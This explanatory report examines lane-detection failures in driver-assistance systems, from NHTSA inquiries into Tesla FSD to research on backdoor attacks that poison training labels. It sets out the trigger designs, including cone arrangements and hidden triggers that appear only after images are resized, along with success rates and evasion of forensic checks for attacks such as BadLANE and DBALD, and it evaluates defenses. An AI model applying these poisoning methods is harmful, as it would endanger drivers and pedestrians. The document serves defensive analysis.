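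NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether FSD detects when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warns the driver in time, not whether it finds lane lines correctly. In a statement quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency says FSD relies on cameras alone and plots its path from traffic signals, vehicles, pedestrians and the road. Sun glare is also one of LanEvil's illusions, but fog and dust affect the whole image. A fence shadow may be harder for a warning system to detect, because the camera is working normally and the picture is clear.

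In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for material on an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA Presses Tesla to Hand Over "Radar Saves Us" Document* (2026, in Chinese). That material may reveal more about the value of a second sensor, since Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

A separate investigation is more relevant to lane position. Xinhua's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2026, in Chinese) describes 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. A car can enter the wrong lane because it misread the markings, but also because it misread a sign or planned badly.

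Individual crash records rarely show what caused the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports a fatal crash in which a Tesla left its side of a divided highway. The published record confirms that driver assistance was on, but redactions hide other details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem in other federal records. Without the camera images and the lane positions the software calculated, outside researchers can't tell whether a shadow, a glare patch or something else sent the car off course.

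## Can poisoned training data plant a hidden fault in a lane detector?

In experiments, poisoned training data can plant a fault in a lane detector that is hard to find afterward. Developers of driving software often pay outside firms to mark the lane lines in their training images. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that one of these firms is dishonest. The firm can alter a small share of the data but does not control the training or know what type of detector the customer will use. BadLANE studies much the same threat.

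### Traffic cones as a trigger

Han and colleagues used two traffic cones, in a set arrangement and position beside the lane, as the trigger. Cones look ordinary on a road, but that exact arrangement almost never occurs by chance. The researchers tampered with up to 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images and trained four detectors (SCNN, LaneATT, UFLD and PolyLaneNet) on the result.

They measured the effect as the angle between the lane's true direction and the direction implied by the detected lines. With the cones in view, the tampered detectors were off by an average of 18.5 degrees (UFLD) to 25.7 degrees (LaneATT), while untampered detectors were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same images. Without the cones, the two kinds of detector were about equally accurate. Twenty tampered images, about one in 180, were enough to cause errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees.

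Anyone who checks the labels can see false lane lines, so Han and colleagues also built a version of the attack in which the images and labels look correct. The trigger and the mismatch between image and label appear only when the training software shrinks the images. This version caused errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

Han and colleagues then installed tampered detectors on two driverless test vehicles. One vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees. They show pictures and videos of the tests but give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked outdoors.

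A fixed trigger is less reliable on a moving car, because a detector that has learned one appearance of the cones may not respond to others. As the car approaches, the cones grow, move down the image and change shape, and rain or dusk alters their color and contrast. A brief response would do little harm, because a single bad frame hardly moves the car.

### BadLANE's results

Xinwei Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed BadLANE to overcome this weakness. Its trigger has no fixed shape, so it still works when the viewpoint changes, and they prepared the attack for varied weather and light. They tested four effects: the detected lanes vanish, straighten, rotate or shift sideways.

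For shifted lanes, the average attack success rate on four detectors was between 83% and 95%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so ordinary testing would probably miss the fault.

BadLANE's gain over earlier attacks averaged 25.15 percentage points but varied widely between the four effects. It was 61.16 points for vanishing lanes, about three fifths of the four gains combined, and 0.45 points for straightened lanes. The gains for the other two effects were 24.47 and 14.53 points.

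The gain for straightening is tiny because every attack scored about 87% to 95%. Most lanes in road images are already nearly straight, so a detector that ignores the trigger still places most of its points where the attacker wants them, and those points count as successes.

The success rates for shifted lanes seem to have a similar problem. In the tables, failed attacks still scored about 53%, which suggests that a detector scores about that much even when its backdoor does not respond. A possible cause is TuSimple's scoring program, which also gives credit for image rows where neither the label nor the detector places a lane. If 53% counts as zero, success rates of 83% to 95% become about 64% to 89%, so the attack still works, but less completely than the original figures suggest. Han and colleagues had already objected that two attacks with the same success rate can have very different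 effects on a car's direction, which is why they measured angles.

### The robot trial

Xinwei Zhang and colleagues also tested BadLANE on JetBot, the type of small robot used for LanEvil's track tests. In 180 indoor runs at 1 km/h, the robot left its lane in 5% to 10% of clean runs, 90% to 95% of runs with mud stickers, and 75% to 85% of runs with a dirty lens.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the trial provides little evidence about what would happen to a car at speed. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car covers 20 meters every second, so a patch of mud might be in view for only a second or two. A dirty lens is more worrying because the dirt stays in view for the whole drive and can get there by accident.

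These rates alone also don't show how well an untampered detector would perform with the same mud. LanEvil's JetBot failed most of its runs on altered tracks without any backdoor. Testing an untampered detector on the same stickers would separate the backdoor's effect from that of ordinary dirt.

### A retest and a stealthier attack

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, which Yifan Liao and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, criticizes BadLANE's triggers as conspicuous and poorly placed. Two of the eight researchers, including Liao, are affiliated with the Chinese carmaker Changan. Their own attack, DBALD, uses triggers that blend into the road scene. They compared it with BadLANE and with the cone attack on four detectors, and ran a forensic tool that looks for signs of artificial images over the tampered pictures. The success rates below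 are averages over the four detectors, calculated from their results:

| Attack | Success, TuSimple | Success, CULane | Tampered images flagged, TuSimple | Tampered images flagged, CULane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' attack | 83.5% | 65.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| BadLANE | 83.8% | 61.1% | 35.6% | 59.3% |
| DBALD | 90.1% | 71.8% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

On TuSimple's highway images, BadLANE's success rate was about 90% or higher on three detectors, close to the original results, but only 63% on ADNet, a detector from 2023. It did much worse on CULane, which has more city streets and traffic, and had no real advantage over the older attack on either dataset. The comparison did not add the changes of viewpoint and weather that BadLANE was built to withstand, so it doesn't refute the original paper, but it suggests that BadLANE's advantage is limited to those changes.

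The retest also qualifies the claim that clean Accuracy stays almost the same. On CULane, BadLANE lowered the clean Accuracy of RESA, a segmentation model, from 78.98% to 72.81%. A developer might notice a six-point loss, but only by comparing the detector with an untampered version.

False alarms limit the forensic tool's value as a defense against BadLANE, even though it caught 59.3% of the tampered images. Liao and colleagues report only that the tool was more than 90% accurate on clean images. In a set of 10,000 images with 1,000 tampered ones, it would catch about 593 of the tampered images and might also flag up to 900 clean ones. Someone would have to inspect every flagged image. The tool was almost useless against DBALD. A vision-language model that they asked to look for anomalies did no better, spotting 6% of DBALD's images with cones and 3% of those with mud.

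DBALD was less effective outdoors. Liao and colleagues photographed cones at four closed-road sites by day and night, and the attack succeeded on 57% of 100 images, compared with 74% for the same detector and attack effect on CULane. On 50 photographs with mud, the success rate was 62%. Both tests used still images, and the detector did not steer a vehicle.

The 57% is probably evidence that the attack worked. It would be very weak evidence if failed attacks scored 53% here too, but a much smaller version of DBALD's trigger scored only 32% on CULane. A failed attack should score no more than that, though its score could be different on the closed-road photographs.

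### Removing a backdoor after training

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the detector further on clean data to try to remove the false association. For BadLANE, 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of this retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only 7.41 points. The same amount of retraining reduced DBALD's success rate from 74.19% to 63.68%.

Another defense is pruning, which removes some of the model's artificial neurons to try to eliminate those that carry the backdoor. Pruning damaged both BadLANE's backdoor and normal lane detection, and Han and colleagues found the same with their attack. For DBALD, heavy pruning cut the attack's success rate to 15.87%, but Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.20% to 21.19%, which would leave the detector useless.

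More specialized defenses exist, mostly for other kinds of model. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), backdoor research has traditionally concentrated on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The method in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs only a tiny set of clean images to weaken a classifier's backdoor, but it works by widening the gap between the attacker's class and the others. A lane detector outputs positions, so it has no single class for the attacker to choose.

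The closest work is on gaze estimation, which calculates where a person is looking and can help a car monitor its driver's attention. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why defenses for classifiers fail on it. Many check every possible class, but a gaze direction can take infinitely many values. Others look for a few corrupted neurons, whereas in a gaze model all the neurons in the layer before the output contribute to the false answer.

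SecureGaze builds on a method that the same team introduced in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024). It searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give nearly the same answer for many different images. If it finds one, the model probably has a backdoor. SecureGaze did better than seven defenses adapted from work on classifiers.

The same search might expose a lane detection backdoor that makes all lanes vanish, because the output is then the same for every image. It would probably miss one that shifts the lanes, because shifted lanes still follow the shape of each road and the outputs still differ from image to image. SecureGaze would need to be tested on lane detectors before anyone could assume that it protects them.

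A defense can also check each image as it arrives. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, which changes the foreground and background of an image and measures how much the model's confidence varies. When the background changes, the model's confidence stays unusually steady on images with a trigger. TRACE needs no access to the model's inner workings, which would suit a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier. But it was built for models that find objects such as cars and pedestrians, and it has to run the model several times on each image. OpenPilot needs new lane positions 20 times a second, which leaves little time for repeated runs.

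Liao and colleagues used general forensic tools because they knew of no detector made for lane detection backdoors. For now, preventing the tampering looks more practical than repairing the model.

### What data checks could catch

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in four countries, recommends recording where data came from and who changed it. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and digital signatures, which show who approved each version.

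These checks reveal tampering that happens after someone signs the data, but they don't show whether the data was accurate when it was signed. If the labeling firm is the attacker, its false lane lines will carry a valid signature. The guidance also recommends that developers verify datasets before using them, but warns that changes that look valid to a human reviewer are harder to stop.

The checks would help most when a carmaker records its own images and sends them out only for labeling. If it takes back only the labels and trains on its original images, no picture the supplier altered reaches the model. This would also stop the version of the cone attack that hides the trigger until the image is shrunk. The supplier could still mislabel pictures that already contained a suitable pattern, but there may be few of them. Liao and colleagues found no mud-like textures in their clean images,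 and cone-like shapes in only 129. A developer who buys a complete dataset has no original images to train on instead.

Labels need a separate check, such as having a second firm label a random sample of the images. If a tenth of the images are tampered with, as in BadLANE, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one tampered image. But if only 20 of 3,626 images are tampered with, even a sample of 100 has a 57% chance of including none. The second firm should also see the images at the size the training software uses, or it will miss a trigger that appears only after the images are shrunk.

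Two other suggestions from the NSA guidance look weaker for lane detection. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, but the cone attack worked with about 180 clean images for every tampered one. The other is to combine several models so that a backdoor in one can't determine the result. Using different types of detector would not be enough, because the same tampered images affected all four types that Han and colleagues tried. The models would have to be trained on data labeled by different suppliers.

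If every check misses a backdoor and it is discovered later, good records let the developer trace which models were trained on the suspect supplier's data. The developer can then remove that data and retrain those models from scratch.
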